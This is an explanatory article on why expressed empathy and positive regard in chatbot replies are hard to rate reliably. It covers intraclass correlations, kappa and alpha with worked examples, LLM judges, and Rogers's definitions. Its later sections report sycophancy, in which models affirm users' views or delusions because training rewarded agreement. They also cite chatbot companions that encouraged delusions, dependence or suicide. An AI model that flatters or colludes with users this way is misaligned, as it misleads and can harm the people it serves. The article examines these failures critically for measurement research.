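# Why empathy and regard in AI model outputs are hard to rate reliably

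## What is being rated, and how agreement between raters is measured

Psychologists look for empathy and positive regard in the way one person helps another. Expressed empathy is an understanding of someone's feelings and viewpoint that shows in what the helper says. Positive regard is warm acceptance of a person, and psychologists call it unconditional when it does not depend on what the person says or does. Psychotherapy researchers have had outside observers score both qualities from recordings and transcripts since the 1950s and 1960s. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now want similar scores for their models' replies and increasingly have another language model do the scoring. A score is of little use if it depends mainly on which rater gave it, so both groups need to measure how much raters agree.

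In a made-up exchange, someone writes to a chatbot: "My dad died in March, and at work they act as if I should be over it. I can't concentrate on anything." One possible reply is sympathetic: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Grief has no timetable, and many people feel this way for months. Be gentle with yourself." Another is more of a question: "So you're missing him, and the people around you have stopped making room for that. What are your days at work like?"

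Three careful readers score both replies for empathy from 1 to 5. Ruth gives the sympathetic reply a 5 and the questioning reply a 3, because she looks for warmth and finds no comforting words in the question. Ivan gives them a 2 and a 4, because he thinks "many people feel this way" could be said to anyone in mourning, while the questioning reply addresses this person's actual complaint about the colleagues. Mei sees the replies as Ruth does but marks more strictly, so she gives them a 3 and a 1. Ruth and Mei agree about what empathy looks like and differ only on what score it deserves, while Ivan disagrees with both of them about what it looks like. Most of the statistics below are meant to separate these two kinds of disagreement.

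Real raters split in the same way. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had several kinds of rater score 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts read this as dismissing the person's feelings because it treated their trouble as something everybody has. Among the lay raters, one marked the reply as validating emotions, another as encouraging the person to say more, a third as demonstrating understanding, and only one as dismissive.

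### Who gives the scores, and what for

Trained observers score using a rubric, a set of written questions, scale points and examples. Kumar and colleagues write that coders in communication research usually train together in rounds until their agreement passes a set minimum. Crowdworkers, whom researchers pay online for small tasks, mostly get little or no training. In the data Kumar and colleagues assembled, some replies had a score from only one crowdworker, and some conversations had scores from as many as eleven.

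The person who receives the response can also rate it. Unlike an outside rater's score, theirs measures received empathy, which is how far they feel understood. Nobody else can observe this, so an outside rater can at most guess at it from the text.

A model judge is a language model prompted to score text, a method the technical literature often calls LLM-as-a-judge. The developer writes the instructions into the prompt and need not retrain the model for the task. The prompt that Kumar and colleagues used contained, in order, an account of empathic communication drawn from research, three example conversations with experts' scores, the conversation to score, and the scale to use. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), four model judges each scored ten replies to each of 1,000 mental-health conversations on seven attributes, including empathy,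 for a total of 70,000 scores per judge.

That volume is the main attraction. Few organisations could pay clinicians to read so much, and automatic measures that count the words a reply shares with a reference answer miss its emotional quality. Some kind of check is also needed. Kumar and colleagues point to cases in which chatbot companions encouraged delusional thinking, emotional dependence or suicide, and to research showing that the level of empathic support varies with the user's demographic group. They add that further training may unexpectedly change how a model talks to people. To catch such a change before release or during use, a developer has to score many replies repeatedly.

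A model judge's consistency is weak evidence of reliability, though it is easily mistaken for it. Kumar and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero so that the same prompt would give consistent output. *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (Tinsley and Weiss, 1975), the standard treatment of the subject for counselling research, warns against rating the same material twice and reporting how well the ratings match. Three raters who disagreed completely with each other would all pass that test if each gave the same ratings both times.

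### Same order or same score

Inter-rater reliability is how closely raters agree on the relative order and spacing of the items. Absolute agreement is how closely their actual scores for each item match. Ruth and Mei have perfect reliability on the two replies but no absolute agreement.

The usual measure for numerical scales is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out the model behind it. The score that rater $j$ gives to item $i$ is a sum:

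$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $r_i$ is how far item $i$ truly lies above or below it. The term $c_j$ is the rater's general leniency or severity, and $v_{ij}$ is everything else, including any special liking that this rater has for this item. Ruth and Mei differ in $c$. Ruth and Ivan differ in $v$. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the variance of each term, the ICC has a consistency form and an absolute-agreement form:

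$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

The agreement and consistency forms of the intraclass correlation differ only in how they treat the rater variance $\sigma_c^2$. The agreement form counts it as error and the consistency form omits it, so the consistency figure is higher whenever raters differ in severity.

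Nobody observes these variances directly. Researchers estimate them with an analysis of variance, which divides the total spread of the scores into mean squares: one for items ($MS_I$), one for raters ($MS_R$) and one for the leftover error ($MS_E$). With $n$ items and $k$ raters, the estimates for a single rater's scores are

$$\text{ICC}(C,1) = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_E}$$

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_R - MS_E)}$$

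Badawi and colleagues use this pair to compare model judges with clinicians.

An older version, the one-way ICC, lumps rater severity and leftover error together in a single within-item mean square, $MS_W$:

$$\text{ICC}(1) = \frac{MS_I - MS_W}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_W}$$

It suits studies in which a different set of raters scores each item, as can happen with crowdworkers. In that design, a low score may come from a poor reply or a severe rater, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

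### Three judges and ten counsellors

Tinsley and Weiss made up three small datasets to show how much these ideas can differ. In each, three judges rate ten counsellors on the Accurate Empathy Scale, a nine-point scale published by the psychotherapy researchers Truax and Carkhuff in 1967. In Case 1, the judges give identical scores, ranging from 1 to 9, and every coefficient is 1.00.

Case 2 extends the Ruth and Mei example to three judges and ten counsellors. Judge 1 gives the counsellors scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Compared with Judge 1, Judge 2 scores every counsellor two points higher and Judge 3 scores every counsellor four points higher. The judges' averages are therefore 3, 5 and 7, and no two judges give any counsellor the same score.

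The sums are short enough to do by hand. The counsellors' own averages are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, around a grand mean of 5. Their squared deviations add up to 20. Multiplying by three judges gives 60, and dividing by nine degrees of freedom gives $MS_I = 6.67$. The judges' averages deviate from 5 by −2, 0 and 2, so the squares add up to 8. Multiplying by ten counsellors gives 80, and dividing by two degrees of freedom gives $MS_R = 40$. Nothing remains over, so $MS_E = 0$. In the one-way analysis the same 80 is the whole of the within-counsellor variation, spread over 20 degrees of freedom, so $MS_W = 4$. Then:

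$$\text{ICC}(C,1) = \frac{6.67 - 0}{6.67 + 0} = 1.00$$

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{6.67 - 0}{6.67 + 0 + \frac{3}{10}(40 - 0)} = \frac{6.67}{18.67} = .36$$

$$\text{ICC}(1) = \frac{6.67 - 4}{6.67 + 2 \times 4} = \frac{2.67}{14.67} = .18$$

Tinsley and Weiss report the 1.00 and the .18. The .18 and the .36 differ even though both treat differences in level as error. Liljequist and colleagues show that when raters differ in severity, the one-way formula subtracts $\sigma_c^2/k$, the variance between raters divided by the number of raters, from both the top and the bottom of the ratio. In Case 2 the variance between counsellors is 2.22 and the variance between judges is 4, so the agreement form gives 2.22/6.22, or .36, while the one-way form gives 0.89/4.89, or .18. Liljequist and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the one-way formula where such differences exist. They advise calculating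 the one-way, agreement and consistency forms. Near-equal values indicate that the raters share a level. A consistency value well above the agreement value indicates that they do not, in which case a study should report both.

Whether scores need consistency or absolute agreement depends on how they will be used. If the same three judges rate every counsellor and only the ranking counts, some judges can score consistently higher than others without affecting the result, but those differences distort the ranking if different judges rate different counsellors. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot with one model judge mostly needs consistency. The developer needs absolute agreement to apply a rule such as "no release if average empathy falls below 3.5", or to compare this year's scores with last year's after changing the judge.

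Case 3 reverses the pattern. All the scores lie between 3 and 5, and the judges' averages are 4.7, 4.4 and 4.1. For seven of the ten counsellors, the three scores fall within one point of each other. By ordinary standards, the judges largely agree. Yet the mean square for counsellors is only 0.36, against 0.46 for error, and the consistency ICC is −.08. (Tinsley and Weiss print −.008, but their ratings give −.08.) The ICC can be negative because the formula yields an estimate, and here the negative value means no detectable reliability.

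Reliability can be low because the rated items hardly differ, a problem called range restriction. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012) gives a hypothetical example in which coders rate therapists' empathy on a five-point scale. Reliability is good at a community clinic, where the scores cover the whole scale. It drops when the same coders rate highly trained therapists at a university clinic, nearly all of whom get a 4 or a 5, although the coders' errors are the same size as before. To illustrate with invented numbers, a true variance of 1.0 and an error variance of 0.5 give an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1.0/1.5, or .67. If the true variance falls to 0.2 and the error variance stays the same, the ICC is 0.2/0.7, or .29.

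A set of chatbot replies that are all fluent and kind would lower the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters were confused or that the replies differed little, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which. Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the same judges rate a sample that is known to vary. Hallgren suggests using a scale with more points or changing the descriptions of the points.

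One alternative, Finn's $r$, avoids the problem by comparing the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected from random scoring, rather than with the spread of the items. It gives .93 for Case 3. But it would also give 1.00 for three judges who gave every counsellor a 5 without listening. Tinsley and Weiss recommend it only where the range is too narrow for the ICC to be useful.

### Kappa and alpha

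Studies of text often report other coefficients, which start from agreement and subtract what chance would produce. The correction is necessary because raw percentages flatter. In an example of Hallgren's, two coders who each label a random 10% of people as depressed, and the rest as not depressed, will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares the observed proportion of agreement, $P_o$, with the proportion expected by chance, $P_e$:

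$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Two coders who agree on 79% of cases, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of .29/.50, or .58.

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, which makes little sense on an empathy scale. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more. With the common quadratic weights, a difference of one point costs 1, two points cost 4 and three points cost 9:

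$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the proportion of items that get score $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, and $e_{ij}$ is the proportion expected by chance. In Case 2, Judges 1 and 2 are always two points apart, so the observed penalty is 4. Pairing their scores at random would give an average penalty of 8. Weighted kappa is therefore .50, and for Judges 1 and 3 it is only .20.

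Quadratic weighted kappa equals the consistency ICC only when the two raters have the same average, though Hallgren, following a textbook, treats them as identical. Judges 1 and 2 have a consistency ICC of 1.00 but a weighted kappa of .50, so a reader who mistook the ICC for kappa would miss that one judge rates higher than the other on average.

Weighted kappa works for two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number and copes with missing scores, which makes it convenient for crowdworkers' data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

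$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For interval scales, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool. In Case 2, the three scores for any counsellor differ by 2, 2 and 4, so $D_o$ is the average of 4, 4 and 16, which is 8. $D_e$ across all 30 scores is 9.66, so alpha is 1 − 8/9.66, or .17.

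Krippendorff's alpha measures the difference between scores differently for each kind of scale, and the choice of scale changes the result. For one small dataset with four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of .74 when he treats the scores as categories, .82 as ranks and .85 as evenly spaced points.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges give the same score | 100% | 0% | 10% |
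| All three scores within one point | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Consistency ICC, single rater | 1.00 | 1.00 | −.08 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, single rater | 1.00 | .36 | −.07 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval scale | 1.00 | .17 | −.10 |
| Finn's *r* | 1.00 | .40 | .93 |

Researchers who test model judges have often instead treated the experts' middle score as the truth and computed how often the judge matches it, usually as an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms. Kumar and colleagues object that this counts a near match as simply wrong, and that the result depends on the scale. If researchers first divide the scale into "low" and "high", the result also depends on where they divide it. In Kumar and colleagues' data, changing the dividing point moved one comparison between 45 and 94.7 out of 100.

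### One rater or several

All the ICCs so far describe one rater's scores. An average of several raters is more reliable, because their separate errors partly cancel. If a single rater has reliability $r_1$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ such raters:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

With $r_1 = .40$ and four raters, the reliability of the average rating is 1.6/2.2, or .73. It would be .57 with two raters and .84 with eight, so the first few added raters bring most of the gain.

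Both figures are correct, and a study can quote either, so readers have to check which one it reports. The right one depends on how the scores will be used. If four people score 100 replies as a check, and then one of them scores the other 10,000 alone, .40 applies to the 10,000. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If four raters all mistake condolences for empathy, their average will be very stable but will contain the same mistake. Running one model judge four times may have the same problem.

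### Labels and validity

Papers usually describe a coefficient with a label such as "good" or "moderate", but the commonly used sets of cut-offs that Hallgren lists differ. A value of .62 is "substantial" in Landis and Koch's scheme for kappa and "good" in Cicchetti's for the ICC. An ICC of .62 is only "moderate" by the thresholds that Badawi and colleagues take from Koo and Li's *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (2016). Krippendorff would discount conclusions from any variable with a value below .67, though he based that limit on his own experience in content analysis and accepted that the right standard varies with the study.

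The choice of coefficient also affects the label. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, gave guidelines for choosing among six forms of the ICC; Koo and Li count ten. A coefficient is hard to interpret unless its exact form is reported. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, note that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, which lets a researcher pick the one that looks best. In Case 2, the same thirty numbers give an "excellent" 1.00 and a "poor" .18.

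Kumar and colleagues call the mapping from kappa values to verbal labels arbitrary. They instead compare a model judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other on the same question. A judge that agrees with experts about as well as they agree among themselves has done as well as can be expected. This comparison is more informative than a label, but it is relative. If experts agree poorly, a judge can match their level of agreement and its scores will still be poor measurements. Kumar and colleagues take weak expert agreement as a sign that the question may need rewriting.

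A reliability coefficient from one study can't be assumed to hold in another, because it depends on the items, the scale and the raters together. Tinsley and Weiss therefore call it unacceptable to cite reliability that other investigators found in other research. By the same reasoning, a model judge that agreed with clinicians on counselling transcripts still needs testing on customer-service chats.

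Even a high, correctly computed coefficient does not establish construct validity, which is whether the scores measure the quality they are named after, in this case empathy. Low reliability limits validity, since scores that are mostly noise cannot track anything, but high reliability does not guarantee it. Suppose the rubric for the bereaved person's message gave one point for each phrase of condolence. Ruth, Ivan and Mei would agree perfectly and the sympathetic reply would win, but nobody would know whether the person who had lost a father felt understood. Real rubrics face a milder trade-off between agreement and validity. For example, Kumar and colleagues used a question about how far the supporter used "paraphrasing to demonstrate their understanding". Raters can point to paraphrases in the text, which ought to help agreement, but a helper can paraphrase without understanding, or the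 reverse.

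## Definitions of empathy and regard, and what each asks a rater to find

Ruth and Ivan, who disagreed about the sympathetic reply to the bereaved person, could each defend their scores with a respected definition of empathy. Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, quote two that hardly overlap. Ruth looks for what the psychologist Daniel Batson and his co-authors call empathic concern, a group of feelings that includes sympathy, tenderness, sorrow and grief. Ivan looks for what Mohammadreza Hojat, who studies doctors, describes as mainly an understanding of the patient's experience, together with the ability to communicate it and an intention to help. Concannon and Tomalin also cite Judith Hall and Rachel Schwartz, who recommend avoiding the word "empathy" whenever possible.

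The scales that psychotherapy researchers built in the 1960s mostly go back to the American psychologist Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy. In 1957 Rogers listed six conditions that he thought necessary and sufficient for therapy to change a person. The therapist must, among other things, be genuine, feel unconditional positive regard for the client and understand the client empathically. The client must also perceive that regard and understanding, at least to a small degree. These conditions concern what the therapist feels and what the client perceives, so an outside listener's opinion matters only as evidence about those two things.

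### Rogers on empathy

In 1959, Rogers published a formal definition of empathy as perceiving another person's "internal frame of reference" accurately, with its feelings and meanings, as if one were that person but without losing the "as if". A helper who loses it has begun to identify with the client. In his 1975 essay *Empathic*, Rogers changed his description of empathy from a state to a process in which the helper senses what the other person feels from moment to moment, puts it into words and keeps checking whether the words fit.

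One of Rogers's examples comes from an encounter group in which a man had been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator suggested that he might be angry with his father, but the man didn't think so. When the facilitator suggested that he might be dissatisfied, he agreed doubtfully. When the facilitator tried "disappointed", he agreed at once and said he had felt that way since boyhood. A rater who sees only the first suggestion has to mark it as inaccurate, even though the three together are a good example of empathy as Rogers understood it.

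Accuracy is also hard to rate, because the rater must decide what the client feels, from the same words the helper had, before judging whether the helper understood. If the rater misreads the client, an accurate reply will look mistaken. The bereaved person in the earlier example never mentions missing their father. A rater who thinks the message is mainly about anger at the colleagues will take "So you're missing him" for a wrong guess.

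Rogers also saw people reduce empathy to a technique. Early in his career he learned to "reflect" clients' feelings back to them, but the word later made him cringe because his method became known as repeating the last thing the client said. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), a review of the research, cites a count in which at least 70% of Rogers's own responses addressed what the client meant rather than what the client felt, so a rater who looked for feeling words would have underrated him.

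### Three standpoints and three modes

Barrett-Lennard (1981), in *The empathy cycle*, divided empathy into phases. As *Attunement as the Core of Therapist-Expressed Empathy* explains them, the therapist first listens and inwardly comes to understand the client, which Barrett-Lennard called resonation. The therapist then expresses that understanding, and finally the client perceives it. A therapist may understand a client perfectly but express that understanding clumsily, or express it well to a client too upset to take it in. Barrett-Lennard therefore expected measures taken at different phases to be moderately associated at best.

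Elliott and colleagues match each of the three phases to a different rater's perspective. Therapists rate their own resonance, observers rate expressed empathy, and clients rate received empathy. Barrett-Lennard had already written a questionnaire for clients, the Relationship Inventory, with statements such as "He understands my words but not the way I feel." It now also has versions for helpers and observers.

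The same review distinguishes three modes of empathy, which can occur together. Empathic rapport means the therapist is compassionate and tries to show the client that they understand, often to prepare for some other treatment. Communicative attunement is the moment-to-moment following that Rogers described. Person empathy means understanding how someone's past and present experiences have led them to feel and act as they do. The sympathetic reply to the bereaved person is an attempt at rapport, and the questioning reply is an attempt at attunement. Neither reply could show much person empathy, since the helper has read only two sentences about this person's life.

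A therapist can do well in one mode of empathy and badly in another with the same client. Elliott and colleagues describe Mark, who came to therapy with constant anxiety. When he said he felt lost, his therapist answered, "Totally lost, like, 'Where did Mark go?'", and his agitation gradually gave way to a quieter sadness. But over the first few sessions he kept suggesting that his trouble was related to his early relationship with his parents, and the therapist, whose approach put little emphasis on the past, missed it. A rater who heard only the exchange about feeling lost would have reason to score her high, while one who heard all the sessions would have reason to score her lower.

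### How the definitions became scales

Raters typically applied Charles Truax's nine-stage Accurate Empathy Scale to recorded samples of two to five minutes. At Stage 1, in the wording Rogers reproduces, the therapist seems unaware of even the client's most conspicuous feelings and may be bored or busy giving advice. In the middle stages, the therapist responds accurately to the obvious feelings and notices some hidden ones, but often misjudges what they are or how strong they are. At Stage 8, the therapist also tentatively uncovers feelings the client is barely aware of, changes course when a guess is wrong, and speaks in a tone that fits the seriousness of the subject. At Stage 9, the therapist responds to everything without error.

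A single number on this scale combines depth, accuracy, tentativeness and tone of voice, and two conscientious raters may weigh these differently. Some of what the scale measures is also absent from a chatbot's written reply, which has no voice and cannot change course halfway. For this reason, Concannon and Tomalin had to remove gesture and other non-verbal cues when they adapted a later instrument, the Therapist Empathy Scale, to rate chatbots.

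Robert Carkhuff made a simpler scale with five levels. A rater compares what the helper said with what the client had just said.

| Level | What the reply does with the client's words |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores them, or takes a great deal away from them |
| 2 | Responds to them but loses a noticeable part of the feeling |
| 3 | Matches them in feeling and meaning, so that the two are interchangeable |
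| 4 | Adds noticeably, by voicing a feeling somewhat deeper than the client expressed |
| 5 | Adds a great deal, by accurately voicing feelings the client could not have put into words |

Carkhuff regarded Level 3 as the minimum for helping anyone, but others in Rogers's circle would have been content with it. Rogers quotes a manual by Eugene Gendlin and Mary Hendricks that teaches ordinary people to listen by saying back what the other person means and never adding anything the person didn't express. Someone who followed this advice perfectly would get a 3 out of 5 from Carkhuff's raters. Rogers himself wanted helpers to sense meanings a person is barely aware of, but to leave alone feelings the person is completely unaware of, because uncovering those would be too threatening. A rater can seldom tell from a transcript which kind of feeling or meaning a helper has responded to.

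Raters can apply these scales most easily to helpers who talk as Rogers's students did. In a longer, book-chapter version of their review, Elliott and colleagues object that the Truax and Carkhuff scales focus on one kind of response, often the empathic reflection, and so miss empathy as an attitude and suit other schools of therapy poorly. Reflections also vary in quality. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023), a meta-analysis, notes that therapists have called such responses "skills" since the 1970s, although in ordinary language a skill is something one does well. The meta-analysis covers reflections regardless of how well the therapist made them. Counting reflections, like counting paraphrases, therefore doesn't measure their quality.

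For text there is EPITOME, a framework that Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They designed it for online forums where members support each other. Raters give each reply three separate scores, each 0 for absent, 1 for weak or 2 for strong:

- *Emotional reactions*: the helper expresses warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak, and "I feel really sad for you" is strong.
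- *Interpretations*: the helper communicates an understanding of the other person's feelings or experiences. "I understand how you feel" is weak because it would fit anyone. "This must be terrifying" names the feeling and is strong.
- *Explorations*: the helper tries to find out more about feelings or experiences that the person has not described. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

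### One reply, several correct scores

The sympathetic reply to the bereaved person offers condolences, makes some general remarks about grief and ends with "Be gentle with yourself." A rater scoring emotional reactions would give it a 2, the maximum, because the helper openly expresses sorrow. For explorations it gets a 0, because it doesn't try to learn more. On Carkhuff's scale it deserves about a 2 out of 5. It addresses the grief in general terms but leaves out the person's inability to concentrate and only implicitly mentions the colleagues, so it conveys less than the person expressed.

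All of these scores follow from the written scale points. The questioning reply, which includes "So you're missing him" and a question about work, gets nearly the opposite scores.

| Scale | Sympathetic reply | Questioning reply |
|---|---|---|
| Carkhuff's empathy scale (1–5) | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| EPITOME, emotional reactions (0–2) | 2 | 0 |
| EPITOME, interpretations (0–2) | 1 | 2 |
| EPITOME, explorations (0–2) | 0 | 2 |

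Whether the reply rates a 3 or a 4 depends on how the rater interprets "missing him". A rater who finds that feeling in the original message will call the reply interchangeable and give it a 3, while one who thinks the helper drew it out will say the helper added something and give it a 4. The three EPITOME scores add up to 3 for one reply and 4 for the other, so the totals make two very different replies look similar.

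On this evidence, Ruth would rate emotional reactions well, and Ivan would do well with Carkhuff's scale. If a developer told them both only to rate "empathy from 1 to 5", their disagreement would come from the instruction. Training them to read more carefully would not remove it, but agreeing on one of these scales might.

### Positive regard

Rogers was interested in regard before he had settled on a name for it. Farber and Doolin's *Positive Regard and Affirmation* quotes a question he put to therapists in 1951, whether they treat people as persons of worth or "subtly devaluate them" by their attitudes and behaviour. The term came from Stanley Standal, whose 1954 University of Chicago dissertation was called *The Need for Positive Regard*. Standal thought that people need warmth and respect from others, and that they learn early which of their feelings and actions will lead others to withhold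 it. They then judge themselves by the same conditions. If that is right, a therapist who accepted only the client's better side would repeat that lesson, which is why Rogers wanted the regard to be unconditional.

In 1957, Rogers defined unconditional positive regard as warm acceptance of every aspect of the client's experience, without conditions, and caring for the client without possessiveness. He suggested that therapists could report it by sorting statements about themselves, such as that they felt no revulsion at anything the client said, or that they felt neither approval nor disapproval. He also admitted that the phrase sounds too absolute. He considered regard a matter of degree, because even an effective therapist feels it unconditionally at many moments in a session but not at others.

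Rogers defined regard as something the therapist feels, so the therapist and patient have the most direct access to it. Gaines, Constantino and colleagues studied 84 patients in treatment for generalised anxiety disorder. After every second session, the therapists rated how much regard they had offered and the patients rated how much they had felt. An observer has to infer it. Truax wrote a five-stage scale for observers, under the name nonpossessive warmth. At Stage 1, the therapist gives advice or judges what the client does, and approval counts against the therapist as much as disapproval. At Stage 2, the therapist responds mechanically. At Stage 3, the therapist cares, but somewhat possessively, like a parent who badly wants a child to do well. At Stage 4, the warmth is free of evaluation in almost every area, and at Stage 5 it has no restrictions. A literal-minded rater could put a sympathetic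 reply at Stage 1 because it includes "Be gentle with yourself", which sounds kind but is also advice.

Much of what Truax's raters look for is an absence, such as a lack of judgement. This is good evidence of acceptance only if there was something to judge. Neither reply to the bereaved person contains judgement, but few people would condemn someone for having lost a father, so this is almost no evidence of how accepting either helper is. Suppose the person now writes, "I didn't visit him once in his last year. I couldn't be bothered." The next reply would be far more informative, because many people would disapprove and let it show.

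Conditions on regard can also be visible only across a whole conversation. *Measuring Counsellor Growth Focus* describes a counsellor who answers warmly whenever the client sounds helpless or pessimistic. The client may conclude that the counsellor's acceptance depends on talking about inadequacies. An observer would give any one of the warm replies a good score. To see the condition, the observer would need to compare them with the replies to the client's hopeful or confident remarks.

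A therapist's regard for a client can be conditional even when the condition is a kind wish. Hendricks (2021), a client-centred therapist, recalls a session with a man who could not bring himself to care about his own life. She grew frustrated and began giving him orders. She wanted him to care for himself, but she writes that the session was certainly not one of unconditional positive regard, because both of them were attacking him. An observer who knew only that she cared how he got on could easily have scored her regard too high.

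Barrett-Lennard dealt with part of this difficulty by splitting regard in two. His inventory has one set of items for level of regard, which is how warmly the helper feels towards the client overall, and another for unconditionality, which is how little that feeling varies with what the client does. A helper who says "I'm so proud of you for staying sober!" might score high on level but low on unconditionality, because the client can infer that a relapse would lessen the pride. A less warm helper could score low on level but high on unconditionality. When raters give a single score for "unconditional positive regard", they have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two.

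Empathy and regard are also hard to separate. Rogers argued that nobody can accurately sense another person's world without valuing that person, and that judging someone distorts one's account of what they think. As a test, he suggested trying to state the views of someone you consider plainly wrong so accurately that they would accept your version, and he predicted failure nine times out of ten. If he was right, raters' scores for the two qualities overlap partly because the qualities are connected, and not only because of a halo effect, in which a good general impression influences both scores.

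### Accepting a person without agreeing with them

Most people find agreement pleasant and can easily mistake it for acceptance. Wilkins, who writes on client-centred therapy, sharply distinguishes the two. The therapist prizes and respects the client but need not share the client's values or beliefs, and should usually take no position on the client's views. Positive judgements are as out of place as negative ones. Wilkins thinks even a flash of recognition ("She's just like me!") may interfere with acceptance.

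In an invented example, a parent writes to a chatbot, "I read my daughter's messages every night. She's sixteen. Anyone who loved their kid would do the same." One reply might be, "You're clearly a loving parent, and you're right to keep an eye on her." Another might be, "You sound frightened for her, and checking seems to be the only thing that settles you. I do think she'd feel betrayed if she found out. What are you most afraid of finding?"

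A rubric for these replies might well ask, "Does the reply validate the user?" Validating someone's feelings can mean treating them as understandable in the circumstances. The second reply does well by that standard because it takes the parent's fear seriously. In everyday use, "validate" can also mean confirming that someone is right, and by that standard the first reply does much better. Raters who read the question differently will give opposite scores, while raters who all read it in the everyday sense will agree with each other and reliably reward replies that agree with the user. Neither reply fully meets Wilkins's account. The first praises the parent and endorses the snooping. The second would come closer without its middle sentence, in which the helper takes the daughter's side.

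Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In their 2026 position paper, *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy*, Anvari and Wehbe trace it to training models on people's judgements of their replies, which favours politeness and agreement. They warn of collusion, where a model affirms a user's delusion in order to stay supportive. They want designers to replace constant agreement with "constructive confrontation" and to stop using users' empathy ratings as the main measure of success.

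Anvari and Wehbe present no new data, but their argument fits the parent's case well. If developers train a model towards high scores on an ambiguous validation question, they may well get more replies like the first one. Their remedy fits less well with the tradition the scales come from. They describe clinical empathy as a strategy for confronting a patient's distorted thinking, whereas Rogers wanted the helper to lay aside personal views to enter the other person's world. He did allow confrontation, but as part of genuineness, the third of the therapist's attitudes, and chiefly in ordinary relationships such as those between spouses or colleagues. So experts who all reject flattery may still disagree about whether the second reply should gain or lose marks for taking a position on the parent's conduct. A rubric that scores acceptance, agreement and willingness to challenge separately would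 at least show where they differ.

### Rating an attitude in a system that may have none

All of these definitions were written for people, and some researchers doubt that they apply to a language model. Anvari and Wehbe grant that models can recognise and label emotions, which they call cognitive empathy, but say models lack the affective empathy that a therapeutic relationship needs. They consider a chatbot's empathy a superficial imitation. Hojat's definition puts understanding before feeling, but it raises a similar problem because it includes an intention to help.

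The usual reply is that raters score only what the system communicates. Concannon and Tomalin support this by distinguishing inherent empathy, a person's actual capacity, from perceived empathy, which is what a conversation partner or an observer detects. They argue that even in humans, nobody can yet measure inherent empathy except through such perceptions, because brain scans and other physical tests are not reliable or comprehensive enough. The two can also differ in humans, since some psychopaths have little inherent empathy but can behave as if they had normal empathy. Observers of people have therefore always scored outward signs, and observers of chatbots can do the same. Concannon and Tomalin exclude a system's own claims about its empathy. When a user asked the chatbot BlenderBot 3 whether it was empathetic, it answered, "Well of course", which they consider of little analytical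 value.

This reply is sound for expressed empathy. Whether "you're missing him" fits the bereaved person's message depends on the two texts and the person who wrote the message, not on what went on inside the helper. The objection still applies to the label. Readers who see a score labeled "empathy" may credit the model with a capacity that nobody has measured, so "expressed empathy" is more accurate.

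The same reply applies less well to regard. A sentence can describe someone accurately no matter who produces it, but warm words matter to Rogers mainly as signs of how the speaker feels. He also required the therapist to be genuine, so merely performed regard would not meet his conditions. The absence of judgement is also weaker evidence of regard in a model than in a therapist. A therapist who doesn't flinch at something shocking has probably had to set a reaction aside. A model trained to be polite may never produce a harsh word about anyone, in which case its politeness gives a rater no reason to infer an attitude behind it.

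Regard can still mean something for a model if raters treat it as a pattern in how the system responds to people. Raters would then check whether its replies stay warm when the user reveals something unattractive. Developers can test this more directly than psychotherapy researchers can, because a client can't go through the same session twice with a different confession. A developer can send a model the bereaved person's message a hundred times, changing only what the person admits about the father's last year, and have raters compare the replies. The same method can show whether warmth depends on who is writing. Anvari and Wehbe cite research in which models' replies to Black users scored 2–13% lower for empathy than their replies to other groups, a difference that a rater could not have found in a single conversation.

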